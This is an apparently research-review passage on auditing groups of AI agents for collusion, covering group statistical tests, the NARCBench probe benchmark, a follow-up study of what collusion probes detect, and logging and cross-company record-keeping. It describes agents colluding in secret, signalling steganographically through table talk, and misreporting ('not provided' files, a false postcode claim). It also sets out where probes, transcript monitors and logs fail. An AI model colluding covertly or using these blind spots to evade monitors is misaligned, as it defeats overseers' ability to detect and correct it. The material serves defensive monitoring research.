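An auditor who compares each agent's score with a fixed threshold is still auditing the agents one at a time. A joint audit has to combine the scores into one decision about the group.

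### Testing for an unknown subgroup

Rose and colleagues state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Either no subgroup colludes, or an unknown subgroup of two or more agents does. Ten agents have 1,013 such subgroups. The definition of collusion requires communication, but watching one another's actions counts, so it can cover sellers that match prices through a public board.

If the auditor suspected one particular subgroup G and knew how collusion changes the scores, the best test would be to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio Λ_G = p_G(s)/p₀(s) exceeds a threshold. This ratio is how many times more probable the observed scores s are if G colludes than if nobody does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects G's collusion more often.

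When G is unknown, the auditor can take the largest ratio over all subgroups or average them:

Generalised likelihood ratio: max over G of Λ_G

Averaged likelihood ratio: Σ π(G) · Λ_G

The weights π(G) add up to 1 and are equal if the auditor has no reason to suspect one subgroup more than another. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and collusion raises each member's mean score from 0 to 1. If the scores are independent, each suspected agent with score s multiplies the ratio by e^(s − 1/2). For three agents with scores of 2, 2 and −1, the factors are 4.48, 4.48 and 0.22. The ratio is 20.1 for the first two agents, 1 for either of them with the third, and 4.5 for all three. The generalised ratio is the largest of these, 20.1, and the averaged ratio with equal weights is 6.6. Each needs its own threshold, set so that honest groups rarely exceed it. If the auditor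 doesn't know how much collusion raises the scores, the generalised ratio also uses the increase that best fits them.

Neither ratio is guaranteed to give the best test. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against every subgroup and signal strength, and they think none exists. To see the difficulty, suppose that ten agents' scores are independent and standard normal when all ten are honest, and that the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

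One simple test uses only the highest score. All ten scores stay below c with probability Φ(c)¹⁰, where Φ(c) is the chance that a single score does. Setting Φ(c)¹⁰ to 0.95 gives a threshold of about 2.57. Another test adds up the scores and divides by √10. If all the agents are honest, the result follows a standard normal distribution, so the threshold is 1.645.

| Scores | Highest score (alarm above 2.57) | Sum divided by √10 (alarm above 1.645) |
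|---|---|---|
| One agent at 4, nine at 0 | 4: alarm | 1.26: no alarm |
| Five agents at 1.5, five at 0 | 1.5: no alarm | 2.37: alarm |

The highest score works better when one agent stands out, and the sum works better when many agents are slightly suspicious. Rose and colleagues make the same argument about one agent's scores over time, where collusion may be rare and obvious or frequent and faint. An auditor can run both tests, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, which raises the thresholds to about 2.80 for the highest score and 1.96 for the sum. This would still flag both groups in the table. But it would miss a group with a scaled sum of 1.8 and no member that stands out, which the sum test alone would have caught.

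The highest-score test passes a group exactly when every agent's score is below 2.57, so it is equivalent to auditing the ten agents separately with the same threshold. The sum test is a joint audit, and in the second row it detects a group whose members would each pass a separate audit. It adds up weak evidence, much as Fisher's method combines p-values, so each agent must still provide some evidence of its own.

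Both thresholds depend on the scores being independent, which Rose and colleagues concede will not generally be true. Agents that read the same discussion may all score high or low together. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.2, the sum test in the example would give false alarms about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Setting the threshold from the scores of real honest groups is therefore safer.

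### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues call their general framework HELIOS and their benchmark NARCBench. The benchmark has three tiers. In the Core tier, four agents discuss one of 50 decisions, from 17 fields such as medicine and finance, and vote between two options. In the collusion version, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for that option and their messages showed coordination.

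The Transfer tier has 36 scenarios of six other kinds, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. The Stego tier has 20 blackjack games, each played once with colluders and once without. When there are colluders, one agent secretly passes information to another through ordinary-looking table talk, using a code they agreed on beforehand. The researchers trained their detectors only on Core, so Transfer and Stego test them on unfamiliar tasks.

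They compared five ways of reaching a decision about a group:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
| Deception Split | The average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier trained on the scores' average, variance and range, and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier trained on all four agents' activations, placed side by side in order of score |
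| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations |

If the scores are normal and independent, Peak Suspicion is the generalised likelihood-ratio test for a subgroup in which one member stands out. Deception Split is the corresponding test for the case where exactly two of four agents collude and both colluders' scores rise by the same amount.

The results are in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two collusion runs score 3 and 1 and two honest runs score 2 and 0, the collusion run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

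On Core, the best method reached 1.00 with all four open-weight models. The other tiers show how much depends on the method:

| Model | Transfer, worst to best method | Stego, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The main result, 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego, uses the best method for each model, but an auditor would have to choose a method before seeing the results. With GPT-OSS, only Activation Alignment reached 0.99, while the other four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.77. However, Activation Alignment was the worst method on Transfer for the other three models.

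A method with a high AUROC can also miss many collusion runs when few false alarms are allowed. On Transfer, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusion runs when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest runs. Even this figure is imprecise, because with at most 36 honest runs, a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups when the tasks were unfamiliar. With eight Qwen agents per group instead of four, the best AUROC on Transfer fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the number of colluders. On Stego it stayed at almost 1.

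The researchers also had language models read the Stego table talk:

| Transcript monitor | Collusion games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples from Core | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of similar signalling | 20 | 0 |

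The fairest comparison for the probes is the monitor that caught 11 games, since its examples came from the same tier as the probes' training data. The last row shows that the conversations contained enough evidence to separate the games, but the monitor needed the right kind of examples to do so, and an auditor of a deployed system may not have them.

### An instruction or a decision?

In these tests, every colluder had received a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction, even if it could not detect whether the agent had decided to follow it. Rose and colleagues took some precautions, such as varying the wording and giving all agents the same final request. They also checked that a probe trained to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents could not do so. But neither half had an instruction to collude, so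 this check could not show whether the main probe was detecting one.

To separate the two explanations, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). Most of their agents ran on Qwen3-14B, in groups of three to eight. Some agents received the colluders' instruction and private invitation word for word, plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to take part, and then turned down the invitation in the private channel. Other agents received the instruction with a note that the choice was theirs, and 1,802 joined while 560 refused.

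Mohsin and Rahman tested three probes. The first followed the NARCBench recipe, which trains a probe on colluders and ordinary honest agents. The other two were their own. They trained one with refusers among the honest examples, and the other only on agents that had chosen freely. They also rebuilt a detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. That paper reports robust detection across several kinds of attack, but its code is not public.

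| Detector | AUROC, colluders against refusers | The same, with the instruction removed | Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench recipe | 0.46 | not reported | 6% |
| Rebuilt detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* | 0.57 | not reported | not reported |
| Probe trained with refusers | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19–45%, depending on the honest examples added |

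The detector rebuilt from the NARCBench recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had coordinated privately for an honest purpose.

The probe trained with refusers had apparently been separating the groups mainly by the text in the agents' contexts, which for refusers included the sentence about their refusal. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context, kept the agents' public messages, and recomputed the activations, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so some of the signal came from something other than the removed text.

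A probe may fail this test only because its input is unlike its training data. But the probe trained on free choices kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so removing the text did not destroy all the information. Another comparison avoids the problem by leaving the text in place. In some runs, the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe trained with refusers still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which colluders acted on the instruction.

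The agents' own choices seem to be detectable from their activations. The probe trained on free choices separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, although both had received the same prompt. Part of this separation may come from the private messages, since a joiner's context already contained its own agreement. The probe was much weaker as an alarm. It made its worst mistakes on honest agents that had agreed in private to share evidence, and training it on more joiners did not help.

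Mohsin and Rahman also object to tests that include the result of the vote. In their committees, a rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. They say that NARCBench's Core tier has this flaw, but Rose and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently. In one appendix they report recording Core activations during the three rounds of discussion, and in another they report recording them at the final vote. The objection that the benchmark leaves out refusers applies whichever appendix is right.

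Text monitors missed most of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's study because the public discussion contained little evidence, whereas the probes had indirect access to the secret instruction. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Their classifier, which used every agent's public position in every round, caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The probes' access is useful if an attacker has given an agent an instruction that the auditor can't see, but less so if the auditor can read the agents' instructions.

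Mohsin and Rahman found little benefit from combining scores. With the probe trained with refusers, the highest score caught 86% of attempts, and a generalised likelihood ratio over subgroups of any size caught 85%. The group methods were better for identifying the colluders. One compared each possible subgroup's average score with that of the remaining agents, adjusting for subgroup size, and identified the colluders almost perfectly. For a given size, the best subgroup is always the agents with the highest scores, so ten agents require only nine comparisons. But the colluders were also the agents whose own contexts contained the instruction.

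### Collusion without an instruction

A probe that detected only an instruction's text would fail if the same goal were in the model's weights instead. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by fine-tuning copies of the model on colluders' replies without the instruction. In ten new scenarios, these agents received ordinary honest prompts but voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time. The probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995 in separating them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies.

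Such a probe can therefore detect more than an instruction, although it may be responding to traces of the training replies instead of a goal. Its threshold also did not work well for the fine-tuned agents, since it flagged 21% of the runs with honest ones. The probe trained on free choices gave no false alarms here but caught only 14% of the runs with a collusive goal.

Another experiment suggests that the direction the probe uses has some role in collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman erased it from colluders' activations, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce that share. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so it is not enough to cause collusion.

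Fine-tuning still puts the goal into the agents deliberately. Rose and colleagues also studied collusion that nobody had instructed or trained, using a setting designed by Xinrui Shi and colleagues. Two agents review each other's work, but a software fault keeps them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway.

Detectors trained on NARCBench's Core tier transferred only partly to these runs. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods based only on scores stayed at about 0.5. A transcript monitor found that agents had stated an intention to collude in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The agents may have colluded silently, but Rose and colleagues leave open the possibility that they judged the work badly, in which case there was no collusion for a probe to detect.

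Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on runs that Shi and colleagues had released, in which the agents discussed the collusion openly. The probe did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89.

Rose and colleagues also imitated part of the Hugging Face incident by giving agents a message board with a request for help on it. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four examples are far too few to judge a detector, and the researchers had also used a probe from one model on another.

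### Can activations reveal joint information?

All the colluders in NARCBench had relevant information in their own contexts, so the results don't show whether these methods can find information that exists only in a combination of agents. A probe on one agent cannot find the XOR secret S, because that agent's state is independent of S. Adding the scores of such probes does not help either, because each probe has learned only accidental patterns in its training examples.

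Comparing two agents' activations might recover S. Suppose an agent's activations are (1, −1) when its bit is 0 and (1, 1) when its bit is 1. Activation Alignment uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity is therefore 1 when the agents' bits match and 0 when they differ. This determines S exactly, although either agent's activations alone give no information about it.

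Real activations would make this much harder. If two agents' lists each held 5,120 numbers of equal size and differed only in the sign of one, their similarity would still be 0.9996. Ordinary differences between the agents' roles and messages would easily hide such a change. The agents must also represent their bits in a similar way, which is more likely if they run on the same model.

Comparing agents in pairs fails entirely if the secret is the XOR of three random bits, one held by each agent. The comparisons show which bits are equal, but flipping all three bits would change the secret without changing any comparison. An auditor would need a method that uses all three agents' activations together.

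Sorted Concatenation uses every agent's activations, but its classifier only takes a weighted sum of them. With two bits and weights w₁ and w₂, the cases with S = 0 give sums of 0 and w₁ + w₂, and those with S = 1 give w₁ and w₂. The average sum is the same for both values of S, so no threshold can separate them. Sorting the agents first could help if their order depended on their bits. A classifier that can multiply its inputs could learn the XOR rule directly, but it would need labelled examples from many groups that use the same rule.

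An auditor who already knows which bits matter can train a probe to read each agent's bit and then XOR the results. In that case, the probes only recover bits that the auditor could have read from the agents' records.

The GPT-OSS result on Stego, where comparing activations reached 0.99 and Peak Suspicion only 0.74, may have explanations other than joint information. The probe behind Peak Suspicion was trained on committee discussions, and one trained on single agents in the blackjack game might have done much better. The two colluders also had long secret instructions that the honest players lacked, which could change the similarity between agents even without signalling. Mohsin and Rahman did not test Activation Alignment or Sorted Concatenation against refusers, so it is unknown whether these methods also mainly detect instructions.

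Neither study split information between agents so that it could be recovered only by combining what they held. A direct test could give each of two agents a random bit in otherwise identical prompts and use the XOR of the two bits as the label. A classifier with access to both agents' activations should then predict the label for new groups, while classifiers trained on either agent alone should do no better than guessing.

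## Records, access and cost in auditing a whole deployment

A joint audit, whether it compares orders, messages or activations, needs records that an auditor can line up across several agents. Ordinary logs often make this impossible. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely recorded whether anyone had approved an action and never recorded when it happened. The program caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs lacked this information.

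### What to record

Each item in the table answers a question from the earlier examples that an auditor could not settle without it.

| Item | What to keep | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text, sender, and every agent that read it | Which buyers had read agent D's false price warning before they ordered? |
| Shared stores | Every read and write, with the wording at the time | Did agent B split its order because of the Lindner entry or for another reason? |
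| Delegations | The task as handed over, with its limits and permissions | Did the programmer ignore the limit on misinformation or never receive it? |
| Tool calls | Tool, inputs, result and approval | Did the order go out, for how much, and had the manager signed? |
| Versions | Model, instructions, harness and any voting rule in force | Did the group change because of what its agents read or because somebody updated them? |
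| Common clock | Comparable times in all records | Which of the four orders took the company past 10,000 euros? |

Timestamps matter most for events that no message connects. If agent B's context contains a message from agent D, D sent the message before B read it, whatever their clocks show. The four buyers exchanged no messages, so an auditor can sequence their orders only by timestamp. If one buyer's server clock runs three minutes fast, the auditor may identify the wrong order as the one that broke the limit.

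*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Such logs are useful evidence, but Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. Auditors therefore still need a log of what the agent read and did.

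Companies may keep all these records and still be unable to combine them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company investigating discrimination by its hiring agents. Twenty agents that screen applications log their decisions in three kinds of database, which use different names for the same fields. One database deletes records after 90 days. The applicants' demographic data is in a separate system with different identifiers. The company recovers 8,200 of 10,000 decisions. If the missing 1,800 come mostly from certain agents or from the earliest months, the company could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the agents as a group.

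### Recording every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves into, out of or within an agent's state. They distinguish eight such transfers. Four involve the context window: observing a tool result, assembling a prompt, shortening the context and delegating a task. The others are writing a memory, merging memories, acting on the environment and rolling back to an earlier state. The harness writes the records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

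Every record has the same structure. It identifies the transfer and its time, who acted and for whom, which approval applied, and how often the agent has already used it. It lists the inputs and outputs, each labeled for trustworthiness and confidentiality. It also gives the results of any checks and the limits still in force. For actions and rollbacks, it identifies the matching saved copies of the environment, transcript and memory.

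Each record stores a hash of each input and output. A hash is a short string calculated from the content, and even a small change to the content gives a different hash. Each record also includes the hash of the previous record, so anyone who alters an old record must recalculate the hashes in all the later ones to hide the change.

With such records, an auditor could trace agent B's split order through the shortened Lindner entry to agent A's note from March. The auditor would still need the original text to see that the manager had signed, so Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep the source text for as long as any memory based on it exists.

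They tested their system on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults of six kinds, such as an agent reusing an approval after a rollback.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log of agent steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

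Removing the links between inputs and outputs cut the last figure from 98.3% to 48.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other group of fields they tested. The comparison favours their system, because they designed both the faults and the records that would reveal them. Each fault could also be traced to one step, whereas in the purchasing case no single step is at fault and somebody still has to add up the four amounts.

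Keeping the records takes little storage or time. They average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte. Writing a record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 82 microseconds for shortening the context. The source text takes additional space, and archiving screenshots can raise the total for a thousand transfers to gigabytes. Checks that call a language model, for example to see whether a summary kept the user's constraints, also use much more resources than logging.

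Missing records are a more serious problem. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an agent may use a channel the harness does not log, or flood the log with events. They also assume that the operator will not rewrite the log. An outside auditor can't assume this, since the operator is often the party under audit. The hash chain helps only if someone other than the operator holds a copy of a recent hash. They describe one logging system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of multi-agent systems, notes that entries in standard agent logs don't identify a person or organisation that signed for them, and that nothing proves the log is complete.

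### A false "not provided"

Access to one agent's records may not be enough to judge even a simple statement by that agent. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs in which the agents acted for different people or organisations. Each agent worked in a separate container with its own files and login details, and could contact the others only through a message hub. The 488 scenarios fell into eight families. Legal work accounted for 224, and the rest included customer records, software releases, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios and had opposing interests in others.

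Shekkizhar and colleagues listed 20 failure modes from these runs. Five concern finding other agents and delegating work to them, five concern keeping facts and records consistent, four concern checking claims, and six concern conduct, such as leaking private information.

In one antitrust task, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet because they were "not provided." Two agents in its directory had these files, but it had asked neither. The lead agent may have overlooked the other agents or concealed the evidence, and Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can't tell which without logs of the agents' environments. Those logs show which files each container held, whether the lead agent consulted the directory, and which agents it contacted.

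The lead agent's transcript may contain no hint of the problem. In 46 runs, a lead agent using OpenAI's Codex harness contacted nobody and never mentioned the other agents. An auditor would need the directory and the other agents' file lists to discover that help was available.

Environment logs do not always show an agent's intent either. If the agent opened a file and then denied having it, deception is a serious possibility. If it never looked, carelessness is more likely, but an agent that avoided looking on purpose would leave the same log. Gaps in the logs can also make a true claim look invented, so the researchers checked claims flagged as invented by hand.

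Another case shows why an auditor needs records from both sides of a transaction. A buyer and a seller gave an escrow service different tracking numbers for a parcel. The service would refund the buyer only if the seller had sent the parcel to the wrong postcode. The seller's agent claimed that the postcode matched the order, and the service's agent accepted this and held the money. But the seller's own filing gave the postcode as 10001, and the order gave 94110. An auditor who read only the messages would see a dispute, and would need the filing to tell that the seller's claim was false.

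Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers used AI agents for much of the classification and may have missed other failures. They also paired each harness with models that suit it, so the effects of harness and model are hard to separate. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, not how often.

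### The cost of searching

An auditor with complete records still has to decide which agents to examine together. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is 1,013 for ten agents. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident form about 719,000 pairs and 287 million groups of three. At one test per second, testing all the pairs would take about eight days, and testing all the groups of three would take about nine years.

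False alarms are a bigger obstacle than computing time. If nobody is colluding, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 7,194 innocent pairs. If ten pairs are colluding and the test flags all ten, only about one flag in 720 is correct. The false alarms may also cluster, because each agent belongs to 1,199 pairs and one unusual agent could set off many of them.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collusion. Suppose innocent pairs' scores follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. To expect only 0.05 false alarms across all 719,400 pairs, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 5.27. A colluding pair with an average score of 4 would exceed the lower threshold 95% of the time but the higher one only 10%.

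The search is much smaller if the auditor writes down specific hypotheses before looking at the data. Twenty hypotheses, each tested at the 1% significance level, produce 0.2 false alarms on average. Some rules can be checked without searching through subgroups. To check the purchasing limit, for example, the auditor adds up every order once. But these checks find only what somebody thought to look for. An auditor who checked only spending would not notice that agents were sharing a method of cheating.

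The communication graph, a map of which agents passed information to which, also narrows the search. If each of 1,200 agents exchanged messages with ten others, there are 6,000 connected pairs, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate produces about 60 false alarms. The graph no longer narrows the search if every agent uses the same message board and the auditor treats all its users as connected. Linking each post's writer only to the agents that read it keeps the graph smaller, but requires a log of which agents read each post.

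The graph omits links between agents that coordinate without messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms not based on language models. Margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit communication channel. The graph may also omit links between agents that received parts of a secret from the same source. Adding links for shared sources and public prices would catch some of these cases but create many more pairs to test.

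An auditor can also test in stages, with a quick test on every agent and a slower one on those it flags. Suppose the auditor scores all 1,200 agents separately and keeps the 60 most suspicious. These form 1,770 pairs, and testing every pair at a 1% false-positive rate gives about 18 false alarms. But if two agents share a secret split by XOR and each looks ordinary on its own, each has a 5% chance of reaching the second stage, so both reach it about 0.25% of the time.

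Testing pairs from the start avoids that loss. A second test with a 1% false-positive rate would cut the 7,194 false alarms to about 72, and a third would cut them to about one, if the tests make independent errors. That is doubtful if they all use the same logs. Each test also misses some guilty pairs. If each catches 80% of the guilty pairs that reach it, only 51% are caught by all three. No series of tests on pairs can recover a secret split among three agents by XOR.

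### Agents of different organisations

Suppose the four buyers work for four different companies and together empty Lindner's warehouse. Each company can inspect its own agent and finds an ordinary order. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, because a company that sees everything its own agents do may still not see the larger pattern those actions are part of. Companies may also be unable to combine their logs to reconstruct a chain of events. None of them can test the whole system in advance, because they can't inspect or copy one another's agents.

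For organisations that work under a common agreement, Reid and colleagues suggest shared agent identities and a common log that reveals tampering. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. The agreement would require companies to report incidents and take part in joint tests, and a shared monitor would look for patterns across all participants. Reid and colleagues have not tested these options. They point out that a signature shows that a company vouched for a record but does not prove that the event happened. Joint tests may also miss behaviour that an agent shows only when real money is at stake.

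An auditor can't count the participants in a deployment without knowing their identities. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Accounts that seem to agree independently may belong to one person.

Someone also has to run the shared system. The Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. A marketplace could do this for its sellers, but the open internet may have no such operator. Sellers profit when their agents keep prices high, so they have little reason to report it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to make monitoring compulsory.

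The strongest objection to pooling records is confidentiality. A shared log of the buyers' activity could contain prices, negotiating limits and customer details, and one leak would expose every company. If the companies compete, seeing one another's records might also help them align their prices.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) also warns about the privacy risks of detailed records and proposes a method that needs fewer of them. A secret key slightly changes each agent's choice of words, and an auditor with the key can later identify which agent wrote which part of a text. The method doesn't show what the agents had read or why they wrote what they did.

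Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the log with keyed hashes, which only someone with the right key can compute. If two companies used the same key, an auditor could confirm that one received the message the other sent, without reading it. The auditor could not tell from the hashes whether two differently worded messages meant the same thing, or whether four orders added up to 12,000 euros. Checking that requires the text and the amounts, which Shah and Kathrotia would keep in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

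Companies can calculate a total without disclosing their individual amounts by splitting each amount into shares with Shamir's secret sharing and combining only the sums of those shares. But someone must first decide that the total is worth calculating, and a company could enter a false amount. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists the general problem of how several parties can reach a joint verdict when each has only part of the record as open.

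A reasonable compromise is for each company to keep its own signed records, share only identifiers and keyed hashes, and let a neutral auditor open the text when there is a specific reason. This exposes much less than a common log, but the auditor would have no reason to open the text if a pattern appeared only there. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The banks were victims of the fraud, so the trial is weaker evidence that companies would cooperate when they benefit from their own agents' collusion.

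Privacy also limits how long companies can keep records. If agent A's original note contained personal data, a deletion rule might require the company to erase the note while the shortened entry is still in use. The hash would show that a source had existed, but nobody could check what was in it.

### What the law treats as the unit

Current law mostly deals with individual AI systems and those who build and use them, according to Anita Srinivasan, a law student who wrote about multi-agent liability for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. On Srinivasan's reading, neither law is designed for harm that arises from interaction between several companies'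 agents. If one company's agent chooses a second company's agent mid-task, and that agent calls a third company's, no person selected the combination. AB 316 does not specify how the three companies should share liability.

Srinivasan is a commentator, and a court might instead treat a group of agents that one company runs as a single system. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents, with the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent. This log would help trace delegated work, but it would not cover the four buyers, because they handed nothing to one another. A legal duty to keep records should therefore also include tool calls and shared stores.

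### Matching records to the state

An auditor rarely knows in advance where group-level state is located. The table lists the records needed for each possible location, in addition to versions and a common clock.

| Where the state may sit | Records an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| One agent's context or private memory | Prompts as the agent received them, summaries, and memory entries with their earlier wording |
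| Activations and caches | Saved activations and cache identifiers, which usually require access to the server |
| Messages | Text, sender, readers and times |
| Shared files and databases | All reads and writes, earlier wording, and the sources of each entry |
| The orchestrating program | Its code, delegations, votes and voting rule |
| Readable parts held by several agents | All the agents' records for the same moment |
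| Only the combination of agents' states | The same records, the rule that joins the parts, and an action that depended on the result |
| A tendency that appears in interaction | Starting states, the connections between agents, and repeated runs of the group |
| Outside the deployment | Suppliers' or banks' records that match the agents' tool calls |
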